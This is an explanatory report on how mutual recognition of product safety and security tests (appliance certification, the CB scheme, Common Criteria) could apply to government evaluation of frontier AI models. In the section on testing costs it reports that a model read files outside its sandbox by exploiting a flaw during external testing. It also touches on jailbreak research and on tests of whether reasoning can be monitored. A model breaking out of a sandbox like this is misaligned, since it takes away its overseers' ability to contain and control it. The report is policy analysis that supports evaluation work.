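# Mutual recognition of product safety tests as a model for AI evaluation

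## What does it mean for one country's test to count in another?

Under mutual recognition, each party accepts specified tests, certificates or approvals produced under the other's system. Governments use it mainly in trade, where it can spare a manufacturer from repeating the same safety test in every country it sells to. Testing, inspection and certification are all parts of conformity assessment, the general name for any procedure that shows whether a product, process or body meets stated requirements. Mutual recognition arrangements have run for decades in computer security (the Common Criteria arrangement), laboratory testing (agreements between accreditation bodies) and aviation (agreements between safety authorities).

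### From the test bench to the market

For example, a manufacturer in South Korea might make an electric coffee machine for office kitchens around the world. A laboratory tests a sample against a written standard, checking how much current leaks into the casing, how hot the handle gets, and what happens when the tank runs dry. It records its methods and readings in a test report. A certification body, often part of the same company as the laboratory, reviews the report. If the machine meets the standard, the certification body issues a certificate and lets the manufacturer put a mark on the product. Permission to sell or use the machine comes separately, from each country's law, which attaches consequences to the certificate or the mark.

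The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires approval for 39 types of product used in American workplaces, including many kinds of electrical equipment. To be approved, a product normally has to carry the mark of a private laboratory that OSHA has recognised. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants*, the laboratory tests and certifies the product and continues to inspect production, while OSHA audits the laboratory. OSHA has no authority over the manufacturer, but it can penalise an employer who uses equipment without the mark.

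The European Union often requires fewer steps. For many products, the manufacturer may declare conformity itself, keep a technical file in case the authorities ask for it, and affix the CE mark, as Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans explain in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, a 2016 OECD working paper. Some riskier products need a certificate from an independent body first.

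A second country can start relying on the first country's work at several points along this chain, the earliest being the raw readings. OSHA's basic programme requires the laboratory that certifies a product to do all the testing itself, but the agency can also admit the laboratory to supplemental programmes that let it use test data from outside parties. The Korean measurements might then support an American certificate, though the American laboratory would still be responsible for the conclusion.

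Certifiers can go further and accept a whole test report with a certificate attached. The CB ("certification body") scheme is a large system of this kind for electrical goods. Its operator, the IECEE, is the conformity assessment system of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international standards for electrical products. IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* describes the scheme as a multilateral agreement among countries and certification organisations. The Korean certifier issues a CB certificate, and the manufacturer presents it abroad in place of a new test. The Chinese certifier CQC can convert such a certificate directly into one of its own, according to its *IECEE-CB Certification*.

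Australia and New Zealand extend recognition to the sale itself. With a list of exceptions, if a shop may lawfully sell a coffee machine in one country, a shop in the other may sell it too, even where the local standard differs.

### Four things a country can recognise

In these examples, "recognition" can mean four things, which require very different amounts of trust. A country may recognise measured data, the competence of a laboratory, the verdict that a product meets a requirement, or the equivalence of another country's rules to its own.

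Accepting measured data commits a country to the least. The receiving authority has to believe that the readings are accurate and that they come from the product in question, but it can then apply whatever limit it chooses. Suppose the Korean laboratory measures a leakage current of 0.4 milliamperes. The product would pass in a country with a limit of 0.5 and fail in one with a limit of 0.25, but the reading is equally useful to both regulators.

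A country that recognises a foreign laboratory or certifier as competent agrees to rely on results that body has not yet produced. The usual safeguard is accreditation, a formal finding by an independent body that a laboratory or certifier is competent for a stated list of tasks. Another is peer assessment, in which members of an arrangement examine one another's testing or accreditation systems. The CB scheme relies on peer assessment of every member laboratory and certifier (IECEE, 2019). Both kinds of finding have a limited scope, because competence in testing one type of product is not evidence of competence in testing another. The US electrical manufacturers' association, NEMA, notes that certifiers in the CB scheme may issue and accept certificates only for the IEC standards for which they hold recognition. OSHA ties recognition to particular test standards and sites, and a laboratory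 must apply for renewal every five years.

A verdict depends on both the data and a requirement, and in an ordinary mutual recognition agreement the requirement is the importing country's. A designated body in South Korea tests the coffee machine against the importing country's rules and by that country's procedures, and the importing country then admits the machine without testing it again. Correia de Brito and colleagues point out that the importing country relies on the foreign body to be technically competent and to know the importing country's requirements and procedures.

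A country makes a much larger concession when it accepts another country's rules as equivalent to its own. It then admits goods that may not meet its own technical requirements, because it accepts that the exporter's requirements protect people just as well. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two examples for goods, the EU's internal market and the Trans-Tasman arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both combine recognition with some harmonised laws and centralised functions, and the EU also has a court to enforce the system. The Trans-Tasman arrangement relies on compatible regulatory systems, similar levels of development and a shared cultural and historical background, a combination that Correia de Brito and colleagues think other countries will not easily find.

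An actual arrangement can fit more than one of these categories. Since January 2025, Singapore and South Korea have accepted each other's cybersecurity labels for smart home devices. Evans and Noro report in *Defragmenting international cybersecurity regulations* (2026) that a basic-level Korean certificate satisfies level 3 of Singapore's labelling scheme. Singapore is accepting a verdict reached under Korea's scheme, but it presumably had to decide first that the Korean criteria were equivalent to that one level of its own.

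### Accepting a test without accepting the rules

Most recognition agreements leave each country's rules in place but change who may check products against them. If the importing country has a stricter leakage limit than South Korea, that limit still applies, but a Korean laboratory may test the machine against it. The same machine can therefore pass the Korean limit and fail the importing country's in the same Korean laboratory.

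Even countries in a common scheme can set their own requirements. The British certifier BSI warns its customers that this applies to members of the IECEE agreement, such as Australia, Germany and South Africa. A mark with legal force in one market may also have none in another. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, gives the EU's CE mark no weight. The European Commission once asked OSHA to accept suppliers' own declarations for certain electrical products, as the EU does. *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) records OSHA's decision not to begin the necessary rulemaking. The two sides disagreed about how much independent checking the same products needed.

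The savings from recognition are therefore limited. An ordinary agreement can remove duplicate tests, the risk that a foreign authority rejects a product over a slight difference in method, and the delay before sale. But Correia de Brito and colleagues attribute most of the cost of technical trade barriers to differences between the rules, which such an agreement leaves in place. Where two countries set different requirements, a product still needs two tests, though one laboratory may be able to run both.

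### One-sided, two-sided and many-sided

Recognition need not be mutual. A government can avoid a negotiation by deciding on its own to accept foreign results. Japan did this when it designated seven certifying bodies abroad under its electrical appliance law, outside any mutual agreement. The EU's "adequacy decisions" on personal data are similar. Once the European Commission finds that another country protects data to an equivalent standard, data may flow there without extra safeguards. Evans and Noro, who count 16 such countries, class this as mutual recognition, but the Commission makes the decision, and it commits only the EU. The decision can also end without the other country's consent, as it did when the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, the decision covering the United States. Unilateral recognition can still depend partly on reciprocity. When a foreign laboratory applies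 for recognition by OSHA, for instance, the agency must consider whether the laboratory's own government offers reciprocity.

Mutual recognition can be bilateral or multilateral. Correia de Brito and colleagues counted more than 130 agreements worldwide in 2016, and bilateral agreements were the most common type among governments. Two agencies can put an arrangement into effect quickly. Singapore and South Korea formalised theirs in October 2024 and had it running by January 2025.

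The number of bilateral agreements needed grows faster than the number of countries. Among *n* countries there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten countries need 45 agreements before each accepts the tests of all the others, and an eleventh has to negotiate ten more. The IECEE system, which has 54 member countries according to CQC, would need 1,431. A single multilateral agreement replaces all of these, and a newcomer joins once. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has long favoured this approach, and its *Recognition of Conformity Assessment Procedures and Results* (2021) recommends that governments help to develop multilateral agreements to avoid unjustified duplication. However, all the members have to settle on common standards, or at least on a common way of checking one another, and each has to rely on laboratories in countries it might not have picked as partners.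 Evans and Noro observe that such agreements often take longer to conclude.

Agreements also differ in legal force. Bilateral agreements between governments are usually binding treaties. APEC's arrangement for telecommunications equipment among Asia-Pacific economies is voluntary, and governments opt in by stages. Certifiers and accreditation bodies also make agreements among themselves, which do not bind governments. A CB certificate, for example, gives access to a market only where the national authorities or buyers choose to accept it.

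However, an agreement's legal form doesn't reliably show how much recognition takes place. The Trans-Tasman instrument is called an "arrangement", yet both countries have passed laws to enforce it. Some binding treaties have sectors in which no recognition takes place. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that governments seldom report on how their agreements work in practice, so the number of signed agreements is a poor guide to how many tests they have made unnecessary.

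### What world trade law asks

Article 6 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to ensure, "whenever possible", that their central government bodies accept the results of conformity assessment in other member countries, even when the foreign procedure differs from the domestic one. This duty applies only if the importing member is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives assurance of conformity equivalent to its own. That assurance concerns the applicable regulations or standards, so Article 6 does not oblige a country to adopt another country's.

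That condition leaves much to the importer's judgement. The two sides may need to consult first, especially about whether the foreign bodies have "adequate and enduring technical competence". Importers must take accreditation against international guides into account as a sign of competence. They may also limit acceptance to bodies that the exporting country has designated. The article encourages but does not require members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks, and to let foreign bodies take part in domestic procedures on equal terms.

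The agreement is even less strict about the equivalence of rules. Under Article 2.7, members need only give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign technical regulations as equivalent. Article 5 also allows members to carry out reasonable spot checks on their own territory, so a country that accepts a foreign test can still check products itself. The preamble also preserves each country's freedom to protect its essential security interests.

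In March 2024 the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade adopted guidelines to help regulators choose and design conformity assessment procedures. The guidelines describe international accreditation arrangements as a way to support the acceptance of results across borders, according to ILAC's *New TBT Committee Guidelines on Conformity Assessment*.

### The question for AI

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. Several governments have created AI institutes to test advanced models, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a report by Howell and Ifayemi for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, suggests that institutions with closely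 aligned functions could come to recognise each other's work. Could an arrangement like those for appliances, laboratories and aircraft spare a frontier model from repeated testing by each jurisdiction? If so, would governments be accepting one another's data, competence, verdicts or rules?

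## How often do different governments test the same frontier model, and is the repetition waste?

In 2026 two governments, the American and the British, tested frontier models before release, mainly by agreement with the developers. The EU requires developers to evaluate their own models and report the results. China requires a security assessment for some AI services offered to the public. These evaluations only partly overlap, because they take place at different stages and test for different things.

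### Who can ask for a test

The longer-standing American channel is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. CAISI announced agreements with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow testing before and after release, with a focus on national security, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests) reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. By May 2026 CAISI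 had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported in October that CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second American channel, which deals only with hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together.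 Under the order's wording, this period ends when the first outside partners get the model, although PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes it as a period before public release, which comes later.

The order lists the director of NIST among the officials to consult but does not mention CAISI, which leaves open whether one test could serve both channels. The voluntary framework that the order called for might settle this, but the White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials had announced its completion on 3 August without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

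It is disputed how voluntary the arrangement is. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that developers cannot safely refuse. Its main evidence comes from June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily force two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, out of public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. These events show that developers have good reason to cooperate, but they don't show which tests, if any, the government ran on GPT-5.6 in the meantime.

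The UK AI Security Institute cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It tests models before and after deployment and helps developers strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In its first two years, it studied more than 30 frontier systems in fields including cyber, chemistry and biology (AI Security Institute, *Frontier AI Trends Report*). CAISI also works on cyber and chemistry, so the two institutes have probably tested many of the same models for some of the same dangers. Their published totals can't confirm this because the British figure counts systems, the American one counts evaluations, and NIST's announcement does not name the models.

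EU law makes developers responsible for testing. Article 55 of the AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which include the most capable ones. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and providers must document what they did. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They normally have to send a report to the Commission's AI Office by the time they put the model on the market, and to use independent evaluators, who need not be government bodies, as well as their own.

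Article 92 of the Act also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, or to appoint experts to do so, if the developer's information is insufficient or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under the Act's timetable, this power took effect in August 2026. Neither the American nor the British institute has a comparable statutory right to demand access. The Commission has also obtained access by agreement. PPC Land reported that on 1 June 2026 the Commission confirmed an access agreement with Anthropic for Mythos, the model whose April launch had caused concern in Washington and Brussels.

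Since 2023, China has made companies assess the security of any generative AI service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and register the service's algorithms with the authorities. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, sees a similar institutional pattern in China and the United States but notes that China's system is closely tied to information control and content restrictions. A company that offered one model in both countries would face two reviews, but CAISI would learn little about the model's hacking ability from a finding that the model respects Chinese content rules.

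### The record for two models

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of partners. Developers usually publish a technical report called a system card with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this pair has separate sections on four sets of tests by the UK AI Security Institute:

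- capability in cyber tasks
- the robustness of the safeguards against cyber misuse
- alignment, meaning roughly whether the model behaves as its developer intends
- how far an overseer can monitor the model by reading its written reasoning

There is less evidence about American testing. Anthropic planned to deploy Mythos 5 at first "in collaboration with the US government", according to its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the US government reviewed the model before it was restricted to selected American organisations. No section heading in the system card names CAISI or an EU body, but this is weak evidence because some headings refer only to "external testing" or "additional external testers". The US government evidently examined Mythos 5 in some way, but it is unclear how much of the British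 work it repeated. The Commission's agreement came eight days before the release of Mythos 5 and concerned access to the earlier model, which does not establish that the Commission ran any tests.

Anthropic released the successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, this time without giving it to the UK institute first. eWeek treats the reason as an open question. One possible factor is that Washington had asked developers to withhold unreleased models from the institute. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the administration has since reversed that request. Another possible factor is that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after an incident in which, it said, both security controls and the model's behaviour had failed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes most of the evaluations as in-house. It credits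 outside testers, including the research group METR, but none of its section headings names a government.

Two models from one company are a small sample, but they show no sign of many governments running the same test. The UK institute tested one release at length and then had no early access to the next, so at present gaps in coverage look like at least as big a problem as duplication. Duplication could become a bigger problem, though. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar institutes, and a developer would face a much heavier burden if each of them wanted its own test before release.

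### What repetition costs

Public figures on how long testing takes are scattered. The executive order allows the US government up to 30 days. Twelve days passed between GPT-5.6's limited preview and the report of its clearance, though that may not be how long the test took. Carvao reports that Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, has called for reviews that take "a few days or a few weeks". NIST's announcement of the CAISI agreements gives neither a cost nor a duration for the 40-odd evaluations.

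Whether governments test at the same time or one after another may matter more than how many of them test. If three governments each took 30 days and tested in turn, a model would wait 90 days. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only 84 days after Mythos 5, so the new model would have been ready before the reviews of the old one had finished. If all three tested at the same time, the wait would be 30 days and no government would have to give up its test.

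Each extra test also puts a powerful model in one more place, sometimes without its safeguards. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Appliance testing has no real equivalent of this risk, because an appliance under test can do little harm outside the laboratory.

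### What a second test can catch

The partner observed that incident, which also shows why a developer might want outsiders to test its model. Government testers have found problems too. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the UK institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before deployment, and CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered flaws that the companies later patched. Developers also test their own models, so they had presumably missed some of these flaws. This is good evidence for having a government test a model at all, but weaker evidence for having a second government test it, because none of these accounts compares what the two institutes found in the same model.

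British work on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safety rules, gives another reason to expect more testing to find more problems. The UK's AI Security Institute found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its staff needed to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works in general, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A team that gave up after an hour might have passed the later model, so a single short test becomes more likely to miss something as safeguards improve.

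Repeat tests are more useful the less their failures overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a serious hazard and each test has a 30% chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, the chance that every test misses the hazard is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% with two tests and 0.3³ = 2.7% with three. If all three tests have identical blind spots, the second and third catch nothing the first missed, and the chance of missing the hazard stays at 30%.

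Real tests probably fall between these extremes. Suppose 10% of hazards lie where no team thinks to look, and each team independently misses two-ninths of the rest. A single test still misses 30% of hazards (0.10 + 0.90 × 2/9). Two tests miss 14.4% and three miss 11.0%, but more tests of this kind cannot bring the rate below 10%.

To compare this with the cost, suppose also that one model in twenty has such a hazard, that catching it before release avoids $1 billion of harm, and that each extra test costs $2 million, including the delay. The expected value of an extra test is then 0.05 × $1 billion × the fall in the miss rate.

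| | Independent misses | Partly shared blind spots | Identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate with one test | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Miss rate with two tests | 9% | 14.4% | 30% |
| Miss rate with three tests | 2.7% | 11.0% | 30% |
| Value of the second test | $10.5 million | $7.8 million | nothing |
| Value of the third test | $3.2 million | $1.7 million | nothing |

If each test costs $2 million, a second test is worth its cost in the first two columns, and a third test is worth its cost only if the misses are fully independent. The dollar amounts depend on the assumptions. If the harm were $100 million, even an independent second test would be worth only about $1 million, less than it costs.

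The sum also leaves out two points against repetition. First, more tests produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, and any one flag is enough to delay a release, three independent tests will delay about 14% of safe models. Second, a finding prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and the British institute cannot make a developer do so.

### Evidence and paperwork

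A repeat adds the most evidence when the second team brings its own questions. FedScoop describes DualChem, a benchmark Scale AI built with CAISI, which has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either harmless or harmful ends. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. Max Fenkell, who leads Scale's policy work, argues that governments need their own tests because models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed ones, doing well without the ability or restraint the test is supposed to measure. Scale sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. If every institute used the same questions, they would save money and move towards the right-hand column of the table.

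Giving evaluators different access to a model can also make their tests more independent. An evaluator who has the model without safeguards learns what it could do if misused, while one who attacks the released version learns how hard those abilities are to reach. Neither result replaces the other, even though a list of tests might label both "cyber". The executive order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not repeat the British work on alignment and monitoring.

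A second government adds much less if it runs the same questions on the same version of the model with the same tools. A model's answers can vary between attempts, so another run does reduce the effect of chance, but the first institute could do that with less effort by rerunning its own test. The remaining benefit is a check on careless or dishonest work. In appliance testing, accreditation and peer assessment provide much of that check without repeating every test.

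Some repetition involves no testing. A developer may have to describe one set of results in several formats, or explain the same safety procedures to several authorities. Anthropic already avoids part of this by using a single compliance framework for both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. It also engages external evaluators under that framework, so their findings can support its case in both places. Common report formats could reduce this work in more jurisdictions without any loss of evidence. Dropping an independent test, however, would lose evidence. In the independent case above, if a government accepted a foreign verdict instead of running its own second test, the miss rate would rise from 9% back to 30%. If its test would only copy the foreign one, the government would lose nothing by dropping it, and could spend the money looking for a hazard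 that nobody had tested for.

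## How does the Common Criteria arrangement make a security certificate count abroad?

The Common Criteria are an international standard for specifying and evaluating the security of computer products such as firewalls and smart cards. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), which dates from 1999, a government agency buying a product can rely on a certificate from another member country instead of ordering its own evaluation. Twenty-six countries ratified the current text in September 2014, and membership reached 36 in August 2025, according to the CCRA's *News and Events*.

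The arrangement is probably the closest precedent for sharing AI evaluations. A laboratory that tests a coffee machine measures it against fixed limits, but security evaluators, like the people who test AI models, also have to look for weaknesses that nobody has described yet.

### From security target to certificate

Suppose a Japanese company makes a firewall and wants to sell it to government agencies in Australia and New Zealand. It first writes a security target, a document listing the threats the firewall should withstand, the security functions that deal with them, and the conditions in which customers should install it. The EU's certification rules (EUR-Lex, consolidated version, 2025) define the security target as a claim about a specific product and allow an evaluation to cover only part of that product.

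The company then chooses and pays a laboratory licensed under Japan's national scheme. The laboratory follows a methodology that all members share. It studies the design documents, repeats a sample of the company's tests, runs its own tests and searches for vulnerabilities. A certification body, traditionally a government agency, oversees this work and reviews the laboratory's report. If the firewall meets the claims in its security target, the certification body issues a certificate and publishes a report on what the certificate covers. Agencies in Australia and New Zealand can then rely on the certificate when they compare firewalls, though they do not have to buy this one.

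These agencies accept a foreign verdict, but the vendor wrote the claims being judged. *Certification and Evaluation*, a critique by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Fuloria, shows how misleading that can be. Windows NT was evaluated only for workstations without disks, which few customers had a use for. IBM's 4758, a device that protects cryptographic keys, earned the top rating under an older American scheme, but the rating covered only the hardware. Researchers including Anderson then extracted keys by attacking the software. Most of IBM's customers hadn't known that the certificate excluded the software.

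A protection profile reduces this problem by setting standard security requirements for one type of product, independent of any vendor. If the Japanese company's security target conforms to a profile for firewalls, a buyer who knows the profile also knows roughly what the laboratory examined. A profile can still leave out an important threat. Anderson and Fuloria describe European profiles for electronic signature devices that were written around smart cards after heavy lobbying by vendors. A smart card has no trustworthy screen, so malicious software on the attached computer can get it to sign the wrong document.

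Since 2014 the CCRA has favoured collaborative protection profiles (cPPs). Governments, vendors and laboratories from several countries write each cPP together in an international technical community (iTC). A supporting document sets out the checks for evaluators to carry out. The community for network devices, ND iTC, says its supporting document is meant to make evaluations comparable, transparent and repeatable.

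### What an assurance level measures

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) describes how thoroughly evaluators examined a product. There are seven levels, and each includes the work of the levels below it. From EAL2 upwards, the evaluators also judge whether the product would resist an attacker of a given strength, measured by things like expertise, time and equipment. The CCRA's *Common Criteria* (2022) defines the levels roughly as follows.

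| Level | What the evaluators examine | Attack the product should resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product as sold, its manuals and a description of its interfaces | No set strength; evaluators search for publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Also a basic description of the architecture, and the developer's test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Also a fuller description of the design, and controls on the development environment | Basic |
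| EAL4 | Also the modular design and part of the source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Also a semi-formal description of the design | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Also a formal model of some security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Also formal verification of the design | High |

A higher level does not necessarily mean a safer product. A buyer may learn less from an EAL4 evaluation of a narrow security target than from an EAL2 evaluation of a broad one.

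### What members agree to, and what they keep

Under Article 2 of the 2014 text, members recognise certificates up to EAL4 if the evaluation follows a cPP, and up to EAL2 if it doesn't. In both cases, recognition can also cover the developer's procedures for fixing flaws. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, explains in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* that when a laboratory evaluates a product to a higher level, other members recognise the result only up to the limit. A German EAL5 certificate outside a cPP therefore counts abroad as EAL2.

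For a certificate to be recognized, Article 5 requires the issuing country to confirm that the evaluation was done professionally, used the accepted criteria and methods, and took place in a scheme under a certification body that meets the arrangement's requirements. Laboratories normally need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories.

Members can refuse to recognise a certificate in several circumstances. Under Article 3, a government may refuse if recognition would conflict with its laws, or if it is considering the product for protecting classified information, though only for that use. If two members disagree over a certificate and cannot settle the matter by discussion, Article 11 lets the one that doubts it refuse it. Under Article 18, the CCRA has no legal force, so recognition depends on members continuing to trust one another, and a vendor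 whose certificate is refused has no claim under the arrangement.

Much of the arrangement's text covers how members earn each other's trust. Under Article 9, a new country needs the unanimous consent of the existing members. A country that wants to issue certificates must also pass a trial called shadow certification, in which experts from other members watch its certification body do real work. The CCRA (2004) procedures required each expert to have at least two years' experience as a certifier. The team first studied the scheme's documents and then spent two weeks on site. After admission, Article 6 requires a peer assessment at least every five years. These checks can show that a certification body is competent, but a two-week visit every few years covers only a few evaluations.

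Many members never face these checks, because they use certificates without issuing any. The CCRA had 18 issuing members in March 2023. A country that only uses certificates benefits from foreign evaluations without paying for its own scheme, and some issuers have come to prefer this. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre cited limited demand and argued that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole. New Zealand gave up its issuing status in 2021. Singapore left the CCRA in 2015 because it couldn't staff its programme properly, but rejoined as a user the next year and became an issuer in 2019.

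Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, had already said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that the scheme was sound but not cost-effective.

### Why recognition fell from EAL4 to EAL2

Before 2014, the CCRA covered evaluations up to EAL4 whether or not they followed a shared profile. atsec (2012), a company that runs evaluation laboratories, pointed out that this let vendors spread the cost of one evaluation over a large international market. A customer who demanded an evaluation outside the CCRA would have to pay for it.

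The management committee proposed the new limit in September 2012. According to a CCRA statement, every member supported cPPs, but two objected to capping all other recognition at EAL2. All 26 countries nevertheless ratified the change two years later, and the old rules still covered some renewals until September 2017.

Officially, the members wanted to raise the general level of security without higher costs or delays, and to make results comparable and reproducible. Gerald Krummeck, the head of atsec's German laboratory, was blunter in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), writing that some countries had apparently concluded that they could not trust other countries' certificates at the levels they had been accepting. A reader replied that the American scheme's concern was more practical, since evaluations took so long that vendors had sometimes stopped selling the product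 by the end.

Both explanations are probably right in part. Cost and delay justify shorter, more specific profiles, but they don't fully explain the cap, because a government saves nothing by refusing to recognise an EAL4 certificate that a foreign vendor has already paid for. The members may have wanted to push vendors towards the new profiles. Distrust also fits the rule well, since members still accept EAL4 work when a cPP specifies what the evaluators must do.

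Distrust would understandably grow with the level. At EAL2, the evaluators rely on a basic description of the design and consider an attacker with basic means. At EAL4, they read part of the source code and judge whether a more capable attacker could get through. If they report no exploitable weakness, a foreign government cannot tell from the certificate whether the product is secure or the evaluators failed to find an exploitable weakness. There is much less room for this doubt in an electrical safety test that measures leakage current.

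The CCRA responded by specifying more of the work in advance. Krummeck thought this would fail because products differ too much for any checklist to cover what matters about each one. He compared evaluators to doctors and judges, who need experience as well as rules. He accepted that two judges may reach different verdicts on the same case, but said each must give reasons that a higher court can examine. The reader who replied to him and a second commenter did not agree on everything, but Krummeck supported one suggestion, that evaluators could choose tests freely and document them well enough for another laboratory to repeat them. A foreign government could then check an evaluator's judgement without having prescribed the tests.

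Even after the cut, some governments continued to recognise each other's judgement-heavy work. Under a smaller European agreement, SOG-IS, they accepted evaluations up to EAL4 without a cPP, and higher levels for smart cards and some other hardware. The laboratories in those fields share detailed guidance on rating the difficulty of an attack. A small group with common methods could maintain more trust than 26 countries could.

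Much AI evaluation resembles the work that lost recognition under the Common Criteria. When the UK AI Security Institute looks for a universal jailbreak, the result depends on what its staff think of trying. Another government can conclude little from a failure to find one unless it knows how hard and how skilfully the staff looked.

Shared profiles would also be hard to write quickly enough. In August 2013, almost a year after the CCRA announced its plan, atsec (2013) counted 119 protection profiles on the official website, none of them a cPP. The first cPPs appeared in February 2015. Work on a cPP for application software had begun by March 2016, and its drafts were still out for public comment in the summer of 2021. At that pace, developers would release several generations of frontier models before a profile for them was ready.

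### The EU lets companies certify

The EU has since built its own scheme, EUCC, on the same standard. It allows private companies to issue certificates, which the CCRA had largely left to governments. *EUCC*, a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes two levels of assurance, "substantial" and "high". A certifier and its laboratory need accreditation for both levels, and for "high" they also need authorisation from the national cybersecurity authority. A private company can therefore issue a "substantial" certificate without any government agency reviewing the evaluation behind it.

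This created a problem for the CCRA's other members, who had agreed to trust governments. In March 2025 the CCRA adopted rules under which the two systems can coexist:

- If a public certification body that is already a CCRA issuer grants an EUCC certificate, the other members recognise it as before.
- If a private certifier grants it, the national authority must also oversee that particular certificate, either during the evaluation or at the end.

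The extra oversight is voluntary. An EUCC certificate is valid within the EU without it, but only a certificate that meets the CCRA's conditions can carry the CCRA mark. EU countries that belong to the CCRA still recognise certificates from outside the EU. ENISA calls the rules a short-term solution and accepts that full mutual recognition between the two systems does not yet exist.

The first EUCC certificates came from a French government agency, ANSSI, which issued two about six weeks after the scheme opened in February 2025, according to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*. ENISA has reported that private certifiers followed, including one in Spain. In October 2025, the Swedish company Combitech added a procedure for customers to apply to the Swedish government's certification body for a CCRA certificate (Staaf 2026, *Combitech EUCC Services*).

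The coexistence rules became much more important in March 2026. From then on, according to atsec's *One year of EUCC*, the EU's national schemes could no longer issue new certificates of their own, and EUCC was the only Common Criteria scheme with mutual recognition inside the EU. A vendor that has a product certified in the EU and wants recognition in Japan or the United States now needs an EUCC certificate that also satisfies the CCRA.

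Governments were still working out how to supervise the new certifiers in 2026. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, acknowledged in its announcement *Workshop on Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2026) that its members needed to harmonise how they accredit EUCC laboratories. Dutch speakers were due to present a "risk-based" model of supervision at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in September, according to ICCC's *Netherlands Update and Oversight on CCRA-Recognised Certification* (2026). ICCC's *Scheme Update of the Italian Certification Body* (2026) listed difficulties in licensing laboratories among the Italian session's topics. In January, the European Commission also proposed, in *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), to repeal and replace the 2019 act on which EUCC is based.

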